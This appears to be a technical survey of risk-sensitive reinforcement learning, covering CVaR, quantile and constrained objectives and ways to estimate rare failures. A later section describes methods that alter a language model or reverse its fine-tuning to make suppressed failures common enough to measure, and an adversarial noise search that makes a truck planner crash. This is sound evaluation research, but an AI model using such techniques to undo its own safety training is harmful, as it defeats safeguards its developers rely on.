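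The level can take any value between 0 and 1, so a table can't hold all of them. Chow and colleagues calculate v at a few levels and interpolate the product y × v(s, y) between them, instead of v itself. For a single policy with finitely many possible returns, the graph of this product is made up of straight segments. A's product falls from 0 to −10 as y goes from 0 to 0.001, stays at −10 until y = 0.04, and then rises steadily to 86 at y = 1. Interpolating between the points at y = 0, 0.001, 0.04 and 1 therefore gives A's exact CVaR at every level.

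Interpolating between badly placed points understates risk. With points only at 0, 0.1 and 1, interpolation gives A a CVaR of −40 at level 0.05, but the true value is −180. Interpolation errors can only make the estimate too optimistic, although Chow and colleagues call it conservative.

To control these errors, they make each point θ times the previous one and put the lowest positive point where the value is within ε of the worst case. Their theorem says that the result differs from the best possible CVaR by at most a constant times

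γ/(1 − γ) × ((θ − 1) + ε).

With γ = 0.95, the first factor is 19, but the bound still shrinks to zero as the points get closer together. They also claimed that a single run finds the best policy for every level and every starting state. Neither claim holds in general, even with more points.

### The grid experiment

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated vehicle that crosses a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles, which leaves 3,312 states. The penalty is 1 for each move and 40 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the trip. On 5% of moves, the vehicle goes to a random neighboring cell instead of the chosen one. With 21 interpolation points, the calculation took about two hours. Lower values of α gave slightly longer routes with fewer collisions.

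They then tested how well two policies performed when the map used for planning was inaccurate. They planned both policies on the original map, one to minimize expected cost and the other to minimize CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving to a neighboring cell, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average return on successful runs |
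|---|---|---|
| Expected return | over 120 | −18.137 |
| CVaR at 0.11 | 5 | −18.878 |

The failure rate fell from over 30% to about 1%. The difference between the two returns looks tiny partly because the discount of 0.95 limits the total penalty for even an endless series of moves to 20. Without the discount, the gap corresponds to roughly ten extra moves on a trip of about 50.

The discount also reduces the penalty for late collisions. A vehicle that hits an obstacle after 40 moves gets a total return of about −22.6, only a few points worse than arriving. Maximizing expected return therefore put little weight on avoiding obstacles near the destination, and some of the resulting policy's failures may come from the choice of discount.

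The equivalence between CVaR and model errors doesn't fully explain the result either. At α = 0.11, it covers errors that make an episode up to about nine times as likely, but an obstacle that moves onto the planned route can make a very unlikely collision almost certain. The cautious policy probably did well because its longer routes left more space around the obstacles.

The evidence for the policy that optimized CVaR is how often it succeeded. A designer who cares mainly about that could instead maximize the probability of arriving, averaged over maps with the same kinds of errors. The experiment doesn't include such a policy, so it shows that optimizing CVaR did better than optimizing expected return, but not whether it would do better than optimizing the probability of success.

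### Where the calculation goes wrong

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can fail no matter how many interpolation points it uses. Their counterexample has one decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take a safe action that returns 0 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In the second, the return is always 10. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5.

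Under the safe action, every episode in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. Under the gamble, the worst half consists of the losses, which have probability 0.2, and enough returns of 10 to fill the other 0.3. Its CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the backward calculation gives 4.

The table shows how this happens. Each row is a probability the adversary could give to the first state. The entries are the resulting average returns after the adversary uses any remaining budget to make the gamble's outcomes worse.

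| New probability of first state | Gamble | Safe action | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the real problem, the agent commits to an action and the adversary then picks the worst row for it. That gives −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, so the agent chooses the safe action. In the backward calculation, the adversary picks a row first and the agent then takes the better action for that row. The result is the lowest number in the last column, 4, which no actual policy can achieve.

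The equation for v exchanges the maximum and the minimum because v(s′, yξ(s′)) already contains the best choice of later actions for each level, and the minimum over ξ is taken outside it. The later actions can therefore depend on what the adversary has done. Moving a maximum inside a minimum can raise the result but never lower it. Chow and colleagues had assumed that both orders give the same result.

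Hau and colleagues show that the decomposition works for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the level, because there is then no maximum to move. They also show why a similar decomposition works for optimizing quantiles. In the method of Li and colleagues, the algorithm chooses levels to make the quantile as high as possible, so both choices are maximums and their order doesn't matter. (They correct one detail, which is that Li and colleagues' equation gives the upper quantile instead of the lower one.)

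The error can also lead to a bad policy. In the first example, the two actions tie in the row that gives 4, so the calculation provides no reason to prefer the safe one. If both of the gamble's outcomes were 100 times as large, the tie and the false value of 4 would remain, but choosing the gamble would give a CVaR of −1,994.

Hau and colleagues give another example, with three actions, in which the calculation fails to select the best one across a range of levels. At α = 0.5, it predicts a CVaR of 100 but selects an action whose true CVaR is 0, although another action has a CVaR of 50. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that the problem can occur at any level strictly between 0 and 1. Several later methods relied on the same claim, including one for planning how automated vehicles move.

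The failure counts in the grid experiment are still valid because they come from running the policy, but we can no longer conclude that the policy had the best possible CVaR. The value the algorithm calculates can be too high but never too low, so it is an upper limit on the best CVaR. If simulations of the algorithm's policy give a CVaR close to that limit, the policy is close to optimal. A large gap could mean that the policy is bad, or just that the limit is too high.

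### No single policy for every level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure by analyzing policies whose actions depend on the level. They define the evaluation gap as a policy's calculated value minus its true CVaR, and prove that this gap is never negative.

The example with three actions has a gap of 100 at α = 0.5. In the first state, the calculated policy takes a safe action with a return of 0 if the level is at most 0.5, and a different action if it is higher. The worst half of the policy's episodes are those that start in this state, so its true CVaR is 0. To reproduce that answer, the adversary in the calculation would have to double the state's probability from 0.5 to 1. But this also raises the level there from 0.5 to 1, which makes the policy switch to the other action, so the calculation can't evaluate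 the policy's real behavior.

Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. The calculated value is correct if and only if, for some worst-case set of factors, the levels can meet three conditions at once: they produce the right total factor for each episode, the factors at each step average to 1, and the policy takes the same actions at those levels as it takes in reality. A policy that ignores the level always meets the last condition, so it has no gap.

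They also show that no single policy of this kind can be the best for every starting level. In the same example, the best actions for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all different, but the level is 0.5 in each case when the agent has to choose. A policy that sees only the state and the level can't distinguish these cases, so it can't take the best action in all three. The original claim that one run covers every level therefore can't hold for any algorithm that uses the same augmented state. Godbout and Durand recommend training a policy for one chosen level instead. They leave open whether a fixed level always has a policy of this form that is optimal and free of an evaluation gap.

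### Tracking the return instead of the level

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) had already presented a method that avoids the problem. It starts from the first formula for CVaR, the maximum over w of w − (1/α) E[(w − G)⁺]. The policy is also chosen to maximize this expression, so the two maximizations can be done in either order. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect methods of this kind.

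For a fixed w, the best policy has the smallest average shortfall. The average shortfall is an ordinary expectation, so backward calculation works once the state includes the return so far. The algorithm then repeats the comparison for different values of w. The table shows the result for the delivery example at α = 0.1.

| w | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
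| 10 | −94 | 2 | 10 |
| 80 | −52 | 16 | −620 |
| 100 | −40 | −164 | −800 |

Each policy's CVaR is its highest entry. B has the highest CVaR, 16 at w = 80, so it is the best policy.

Searching for the best w takes more care than searching for the threshold in the quantile method, where the best success probability never increases as the threshold increases. In this example, the best score is 10 at w = 10, drops to about 2 just above it, and then climbs to 16 at w = 80. A search that started at w = 0 and stopped at the first peak would choose C, which leaves the robot in the depot. Trying every possible return as a value of w avoids this.

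The method needs a larger table because the return so far can take many values over a long episode, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. This is why Chow and colleagues, among others, looked for an alternative. An algorithm can round the rewards to keep the table manageable, as in the target problem.

Return tracking can handle every level α with a single table if the state records how much return the agent still needs to reach w. The table then covers every w, and because the smallest average shortfall for a given w doesn't depend on α, the algorithm only has to choose a different starting value of w for each α. Godbout and Durand describe return tracking as limited to one α at a time, which is true if w stays fixed.

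### Learning from the worst episodes only

When the states are too numerous for a table, an agent can follow a policy gradient, as in the methods for success probability and quantiles. At the best w, a small change in w has no effect on the score, so only the policy's effect on the shortfall matters. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the usual estimate from N episodes:

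∇CVaR ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ (Gᵢ − q) ∇log πᵢ,

where q is the α-quantile of the sampled returns, ∇log πᵢ is the gradient for all the actions in episode i, and the sum includes only episodes with returns of q or less. The quantile method QPO uses the same threshold but treats all returns below it alike, whereas here an episode counts for more the further it falls below the threshold.

The update discards about a fraction 1 − α of the episodes. With 20 episodes per update and α = 0.1, it uses two. The weights Gᵢ − q are also never positive, so training pushes the policy away from its worst episodes but never directly toward its best ones. If the agent finds an excellent route, the update discards that episode. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) named this problem "blindness to success", according to Luo and Delage.

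The gradient also disappears when all the returns in the worst fraction are equal, because each one then equals q and every weight is 0. This often happens early in training, when an agent fails in the same way every time. It also happens when policy A delivers every parcel in a batch of 20, which has a 44% chance. The disaster appears in only 2% of batches of 20, so most updates contain no information about it.

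Researchers have tried several ways to use more of the data. Luo and Delage describe Greenberg and colleagues' approach as sampling dangerous situations more often, which requires some control over the environment's randomness. Mead and colleagues (2025) use return capping, which reduces any return above w to w. The shortfall below w equals w minus the smaller of G and w, so maximizing the average capped return is the same as minimizing the average shortfall. Every episode contributes, as in ordinary training.

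Return capping works only if the cap is correct. In the delivery example with α = 0.1, the correct cap is 80, the quantile of the best policy's return. With that cap, B averages 73.6 and A 66.8, so the agent correctly chooses B. With a cap of 100, A's average rises to 86 while B's stays at 73.6, so the agent would choose A. The correct cap depends on the best policy, which the agent doesn't know when training starts.

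### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles at levels between 0 and α. They add the usual CVaR gradient, weighted by ω, to the gradient of a quantile at a random level in that range, weighted by 1 − ω. If calculated exactly, the two gradients would have the same average, so mixing them wouldn't change the objective. Mixing helps because the quantile gradient can use every episode.

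To do this, the algorithm uses a neural network to estimate several quantiles of the future return from each state. Each episode begins with a random quantile level between 0 and α. After every reward, the algorithm calculates the return the agent still needs to reach the chosen quantile, then finds the quantile level of that return in the new state. In the simplest version of the update, an action at level 0.1 receives a credit of 0.1 if the estimated outcome is at or above the current quantile and −0.9 if it is below. The positive credit for good outcomes counteracts the blindness to success.

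They tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a risky region where rewards are noisier but no better on average. All methods updated the policy after every 20 episodes, and each reported learning curve is the average of 10 training runs.

| Task | α | Noise in the risky region (standard deviation) | Cautious behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.1 | 30 per visit to one cell | take the longer path |
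| Lunar lander | 0.2 | 100 for landing on the right | land on the left |
| Balancing a pole | 0.2 | 10 per step on the right | stay out of the noisy region |

In the maze, the ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new method quickly settled on the longer path. Return capping earned high returns but didn't always find the cautious path, even though it was given the correct cap. In the lunar lander task, only the new method ended up landing on the left almost every time. In the pole task, the ordinary gradient learned to avoid the noisy region, but slowly.

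These results support the claim that the method learns faster, although the researchers designed the tasks to make cautious behavior easy to recognize. The noise is also symmetric and frequent, so an agent that enters the risky region soon gets bad outcomes. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes is a much harder test.

The settings suggest that the method could miss such a disaster. The network estimates ten evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at level 0.05. Policy A's 0.05-quantile is 100, however large the loss in its disaster, so the quantile part can't detect the disaster. In the lunar lander and pole tasks, ω starts at 0.5 and later falls to 0. By the paper's formula, this removes the ordinary CVaR gradient, the only part that depends on the size of A's loss. More quantiles at very low levels would help, but estimating them would again require many episodes.

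The method also learns policies that depend only on the current state, but the best policy for CVaR may depend on the return so far. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates always converge to the best policy of this simpler kind.

### Tail risk in language models

Developers who train language models on groups of attempts would face the same limits with CVaR. In a group of eight attempts at one problem, the worst tenth is less than a single attempt. CVaR at 0.1 of a 0/1 signal also stays at zero until the success rate exceeds 90%, so it is a poor choice for teaching a model to solve problems it usually fails.

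CVaR makes more sense when a numerical score shows that some answers are much worse than others, such as a rating of how harmful an answer is. The developer then has to choose whether to take the tail from the whole batch or from each prompt separately. In a batch of 128 prompts with eight attempts each, the worst tenth contains about 102 answers, enough for a usable gradient. But if a few prompts tend to produce low scores whatever the model does, they will make up most of the tail, and training will concentrate on them. Taking the worst tenth for each prompt gives all prompts equal importance, but it requires many more attempts, such as 80 per prompt to get eight answers in each tail.

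## How each objective responds to a rare disaster

Only some cautious alternatives to the average protect against rare disasters. CVaR, worst-case return and robust objectives respond to them. A quantile depends on how often bad outcomes happen but, at the usual levels, not on how bad they are.

### The effect of adding a disaster

Suppose that a small fraction ε of a policy's episodes turn into disasters, each returning L less than the episode it replaces. If L is large compared with the policy's ordinary returns, the scores change as follows:

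- Expected return falls by εL.
- Success probability falls by ε if the disasters replace successes, and stays the same if they replace failures.
- Worst-case return falls by about L, however small ε is.
- CVaR at level α falls by about εL/α, as long as ε is below α. Disasters then make up a share ε/α of the episodes that CVaR averages over.
- The τ-quantile stays the same, or nearly so, until the total probability of bad outcomes reaches τ. It then jumps down to one of the bad outcomes.

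In policy A, disasters replace one harmless failure in 40. They lower A's expected return by 10 points, from 96 to 86, and its CVaR at 0.1 by 100 points, from 60 to −40.

A designer can make the quantile objective sensitive to this disaster by setting τ to 0.001 or lower, where A's quantile is −10,000. At any higher τ, the size of the disaster has no effect.

Under a robust objective, the score falls by L times the highest disaster probability in the set of models. If the disaster has zero probability in every model, the score doesn't change.

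### Two changes to policy A

The table shows how two separate changes affect A's scores. One lowers the disaster's return from −10,000 to −100,000. The other leaves the disaster unchanged but makes harmless failures more common, so that failures of both kinds total 11%. The robust score allows disaster probabilities up to 0.0056, the upper limit from the earlier example with one disaster in 1,000 trips.

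| Score | Original A | Larger disaster | More harmless failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 86 | −4 | 79 |
| Success probability | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.1-quantile | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −40 | −940 | −100 |
| Worst-case return | −10,000 | −100,000 | −10,000 |
| Robust expected return | 40 | −464 | 33 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.001 | −3,133 | −93,092 | −3,133 |

A still ranks first by success probability and by the 0.1-quantile when its disaster is ten times as large. Adding the extra harmless failures to A puts B first on both, with a success probability of 0.92 and a quantile of 80. The quantile ranking therefore changes when A has more harmless failures, but not when its disaster is far worse.

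Making the disaster ten times as common, instead of ten times as large, would also give an expected return of −4 and a CVaR of −940. Both scores depend on the product of probability and loss. The quantile would still be 100, because failures would total only 4%.

Maximizing expected return selects policy A until the penalty for an accident reaches 22,400, and policy B above that. With CVaR at 0.1, the switch happens at 4,400. A success signal does not depend on the size of the penalty. This is useful if the designer could equally well defend a penalty of 2,000 or 50,000, because it keeps an arbitrary number from deciding which policy the robot follows, but it is a defect if the penalty reflects real damage.

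Rare windfalls can distort an average too. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that returns 10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing with one that returns 100 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher average, 100 against 99. Success probability with a threshold of 100, the 0.1-quantile and CVaR at 0.1 are all higher for the second.

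### How many tests it takes to see a disaster

These comparisons assume that the designer knows the probabilities. An objective estimated from test episodes reflects only the disasters that occur in them. A disaster with probability 0.001 per episode has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of not occurring in 1,000 episodes. If it doesn't occur, A's estimated CVaR is about 60 instead of −40, and A ranks above B even by CVaR, which ranks B higher under the true probabilities.

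A tester needs about 2,995 episodes without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the probability of disaster is below 0.001 per episode. For a limit of ε, the number is about 3/ε. A policy has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true disaster probability is 0.0005, half the limit, it completes 2,995 episodes without a disaster only 22% of the time. If the probability is 0.0001, it does so 74% of the time.

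Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and by the rule above, showing this takes about 300 million miles without a crash. (Their appendix says that an agent has a greater than 50% chance of showing no failures in 2/ε episodes. The correct figure is about 13.5%.)

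The same problem affects training. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of an agent that keeps a simulated human body standing, saved at regular points during training. Reliability didn't improve steadily, and the last version wasn't the most reliable. They argue that the agent rarely fails at this stage of training, so further training does little to reduce failures. Random testing wasn't much help in choosing a version either, because 36 of the 50 had never failed after 500,000 test episodes and the test couldn't rank those 36.

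### Searching for failures

Testers can estimate the accident rate more accurately if they know where failures are likely. Suppose A has accidents only on icy mornings, which are 1% of all mornings, and each trip on an icy morning has a 10% chance of an accident. Only about ten of 1,000 random test mornings would be icy. A tester with a simulator could instead run 1,000 icy mornings and see about 100 accidents. Multiplying the 10% accident rate by the 1% of mornings that are icy gives an overall rate of 0.001, accurate to within about 10%.

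This is a simple case of importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses the term "multiplicative rarity" for failures like these, which need both a rare situation and bad luck within it. The estimate will be too low if the tester overlooks a source of danger. If clear mornings also had one accident per 1,000 trips, a tester who simulated only icy mornings would report half the true rate.

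Usually nobody knows in advance which situations are dangerous, so Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict the chance of failure from an episode's starting conditions. The network learns from records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, because a well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples. For instance, an agent trained to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000.

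To find a failure, the method draws thousands of random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it tests each start in proportion to how often it occurs times the square root of its predicted chance of failure. If two starts are equally common but one is predicted to be 100 times as likely to fail, that one gets ten times as many tests. The method then weights each failure in inverse proportion to this extra testing.

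The table compares random testing with this search on the standing task and on a driving simulator, where failure means hitting a wall. The numbers for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The numbers for estimating the failure rate count the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Find a failure, random | Find a failure, search | Estimate the rate, random | Estimate the rate, search |
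|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Search needed 198 times fewer episodes to find a driving failure and 3,100 times fewer to find a fall. Including the time to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for falls. The savings were smaller for estimating a failure rate, about 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for falls, because an accurate estimate has to cover every common kind of failure, while a search can stop after finding one failure.

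The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to earlier versions' failures. If the final agent has learned a new kind of mistake, the predictor may direct tests away from that mistake, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search and using the estimate from the random tests if several of them end in failure. At worst, this doubles the number of episodes.

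Failure search has since been applied to commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a planner for a self-driving truck. Random simulation found no failures, but an adversarial agent learned patterns of noise that made the truck collide with surrounding vehicles. One search setting produced noise more likely to occur in practice, but fewer collisions. The collisions found by such a search are therefore useful for fixing the planner, but their number doesn't show how dangerous the truck is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that common search tools usually cover only a limited part of the space of possible failures, and develops an importance-sampling estimate with a guaranteed margin of error for a finite number of tests.

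### Estimating rare failures in language models

A language model can fail on a prompt because it happens to sample an unusual series of words. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this happens for a fixed prompt. They note that finding a prompt that triggers a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. Even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if a billion people used the model.

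Their method changes the model's parameters to make the failure more common, samples answers from the altered model, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. It is hard to make every form of the failure more common by a similar factor. If the altered model rarely produces a form that is relatively common in the original, most estimates miss that form and are too low, while the few that include it give it a very large weight and are far too high.

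They tested the method on more than 300 events with known approximate probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, using two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation needed to alter the model. On the smaller model, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. These estimates are imprecise, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no events.

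*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) examines failures that developers have tried to remove by further training, or fine-tuning. It cites evaluations that found no failures, including one with 2,800 attempts. By the earlier rule, that result shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence.

Their method reverses the effect of fine-tuning. For each possible next token u, it calculates

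log pₖ(u) = log p_base(u) + k [log p_base(u) − log p_tuned(u)] + constant.

Setting k = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and k = 0 gives the base model. Higher values of k move further from the fine-tuned model and make the failure more common. In one example, the model has to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing, and at k = 4.5 it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts.

The method then extrapolates back to k = −1, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in k. It estimates the slope from the failed attempts by averaging how quickly each one's log-probability changes with k. Because the extrapolation is long, small errors in the slope matter. If the slope were 1.8, for example, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be about six in a million, and a 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.7.

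The trend need not be a straight line, and the failure rate has to level off as it approaches 100%. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. With about 1,000 labeled attempts and an unlabeled scan, the method estimated rates down to about one in 100,000. It requires the next-token probabilities of both models, which a developer has but an outside tester may not.

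### Limiting the probability of a disaster

The alternative to pricing a disaster, which is to limit its probability, can be written as

maximize P(success), subject to P(disaster) ≤ d.

With d = 0.0005, the limit excludes A, whose disaster probability is 0.001, and selects B. The earlier limit of one accident in 10,000 trips had the same result. Maximizing expected return under the limit d also selects B, and would still do so if the disaster were ten times as large.

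Training algorithms often turn the limit into an adjustable price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximize

P(success) − λ [P(disaster) − d].

The designer sets a limit on the probability of disaster, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. A's success probability is 0.04 higher than B's and its disaster probability is 0.001 higher, so B scores better when λ is above 40.

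If the limit applies only to the overall probability of disaster, the robot can still use A some of the time. For example, if it tosses a coin each morning and follows A on heads and B on tails, its disaster probability is exactly 0.0005, which meets the limit. It succeeds 94% of the time, more often than with B alone. To rule out A altogether, a designer has to apply the limit to each plan the robot might choose, or forbid random choices between plans.

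Many methods instead limit the average of a separate cost. This is the same as limiting the probability of disaster if the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. If the cost can be larger, the average can stay within the limit even when a few episodes have very high costs. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 95% of episodes. With an average limit of 15, the cost in the remaining 5% could be as high as 300.

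Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, start from a limit on the chance of a very low return. They approximate this limit by maximizing a weighted average of expected return and a measure of risk, which they acknowledge isn't exactly equivalent. In the delivery example, with equal weights on expected return and CVaR at 0.1, A scores 23 and B scores 44.8, so B is best. If the weight on expected return is above about 0.82, A is best, however strict the original limit was. If the measure of risk is the 0.1-quantile instead, A is best at every weight.

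### Training under a quantile limit

Requiring the probability of a return below x to be at most d is the same as requiring the upper d-quantile of the return to be at least x. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses the corresponding equivalence for costs to train agents whose total cost may exceed a limit only in a set fraction of episodes.

Jung and colleagues explain that a CVaR limit is stricter than a quantile limit at the same level. Suppose the designer allows at most 10% of episodes to return less than 0. Policy A passes, because only 0.1% of its episodes return less than 0. If the designer instead requires CVaR at 0.1 to be at least 0, A fails with −40 and B passes with 16. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting premiums needs CVaR, while a company that has to guarantee an accident rate for a self-driving car needs the quantile.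 Using the quantile for the car makes sense if the company counts only accidents above a fixed severity and doesn't need to distinguish among them.

Quantile-constrained policy optimization (QCPO) uses a neural network to estimate quantiles of the total cost still to come. It fits a smooth curve, the tail of a Weibull distribution, to the highest few quantiles. QCPO also adds an artificial cost to each step so that the average total cost approximately equals the quantile, which lets an ordinary policy-gradient method handle the quantile. This added cost is positive when the step leads to a state from which the episode is unusually likely to finish exactly at the quantile. A multiplier λ then enforces the limit on the quantile.

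The proofs assume that total cost varies smoothly and that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A disaster like A's doesn't fit the smoothness assumption because a gap of 10,000 separates it from every other outcome, so a curve fitted to moderately bad episodes can't predict it.

In the experiments, a simulated robot had 1,000 steps per episode to reach as many goals as possible. The limit allowed it to touch obstacles on more than 15 steps in at most 10% or 20% of episodes. QCPO kept the share of such episodes close to the target in all three tasks. A method that limited the average number of contact steps to 15 met that limit, but about 35% of its episodes had more than 15. A CVaR method that assumed the number of contact steps was normally distributed met the probability limit only in the simplest task.

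Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the fitted curve. Their method, tilted quantile policy optimization (TQPO), estimates the quantile from each batch of episodes and uses the direction of its gradient, as QPO does for a quantile of the return. (Their printed formula puts the penalty on episodes at or below the cost quantile, which would push the agent toward higher costs. It should apply to those above.)

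TQPO also changes how λ moves. Without this change, λ rises quickly early in training, when the cost quantile can be several times the limit. Once the policy is safe, λ falls slowly and the agent stays overcautious, because costs can't be negative and so the quantile can't be below the limit by more than the limit itself. TQPO makes λ rise slowly when most of the recent quantile estimates have been above the limit, and fall quickly when one drops below it. It keeps adjusting both rates during training according to how many recent estimates were above or below the limit.

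The table shows average return and the share of episodes within the cost limit in the same three types of task.

| Task and target | Return, QCPO | Within limit, QCPO | Return, TQPO | Within limit, TQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals, 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| Fixed goals, 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| Random goals, 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| Random goals, 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
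| Moving obstacles, 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Moving obstacles, 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO had a higher return in every case. It fell one or two percentage points short of the safety requirements in three of the six cases, although Li and colleagues say that it fully meets them. The method that limited average cost kept fewer than 70% of episodes within the limit.

Much of the improvement came from the adjustment to λ. With random goals and a 95% target, the adjustment raised QCPO's return from 3.5 to 8.0, while TQPO without it returned only 5.3. With fixed goals, the new gradient mattered more. TQPO returned 10.3 without the adjustment, compared with 4.7 for QCPO with it.

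All of these limits allow bad episodes at least 5% of the time. A limit of 0.0005 is a hundred times stricter, and sampled batches contain too little information to enforce it. Jung and colleagues measured violations over the latest 100 episodes, which would usually not include A's disaster. Confirming that a finished policy meets the limit takes about 5,990 episodes without a disaster. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a separate set of extreme-cost samples for training. This makes better use of the few disasters that occur, but some still have to occur. Uesato and colleagues propose using their failure search during constrained training, but didn't test this.

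### Planning under a limit when the model is known

If the designer has a model of the environment, an algorithm can plan under the limit without waiting for disasters to happen. Xu and Mannor studied how to maximize expected return while reaching a threshold with at least a given probability. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues study the same problem for an agent that can't see the full state, such as a robot that senses nearby walls but doesn't know its exact position.

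The RAMCP algorithm simulates many possible futures before each action and keeps a tree of those that reach the threshold. It counts every unexplored future as a failure, so its estimate of the risk starts at 100% and falls as it finds successes. An earlier method, RAO\*, can instead count unexplored futures as safe. In one example with a risk limit of 67%, stopping RAO\* early gives a plan with an estimated risk of 25% when the true risk is 75%.

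RAMCP then solves a linear program to find how often to choose each action. After acting, it updates the return still needed and the remaining risk allowance, then plans again. If it can't find a plan within the risk limit, it follows the lowest-risk plan it has found and can report the problem.

In their maze experiments, randomizing choices raised the average return from 645 to 1,167 with a risk limit of 41%, and from 107 to 696 in a smaller maze with a limit of 30%. As in the coin toss between A and B, randomizing helps because it lets an agent take exactly as much risk as the limit allows.

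These planned limits are also far looser than one disaster in 2,000 trips. RAMCP can in principle handle the stricter limit, because it calculates probabilities from the model instead of counting disasters. But it could confirm that a plan was safe enough only after exploring futures with a total probability of at least 99.95%.
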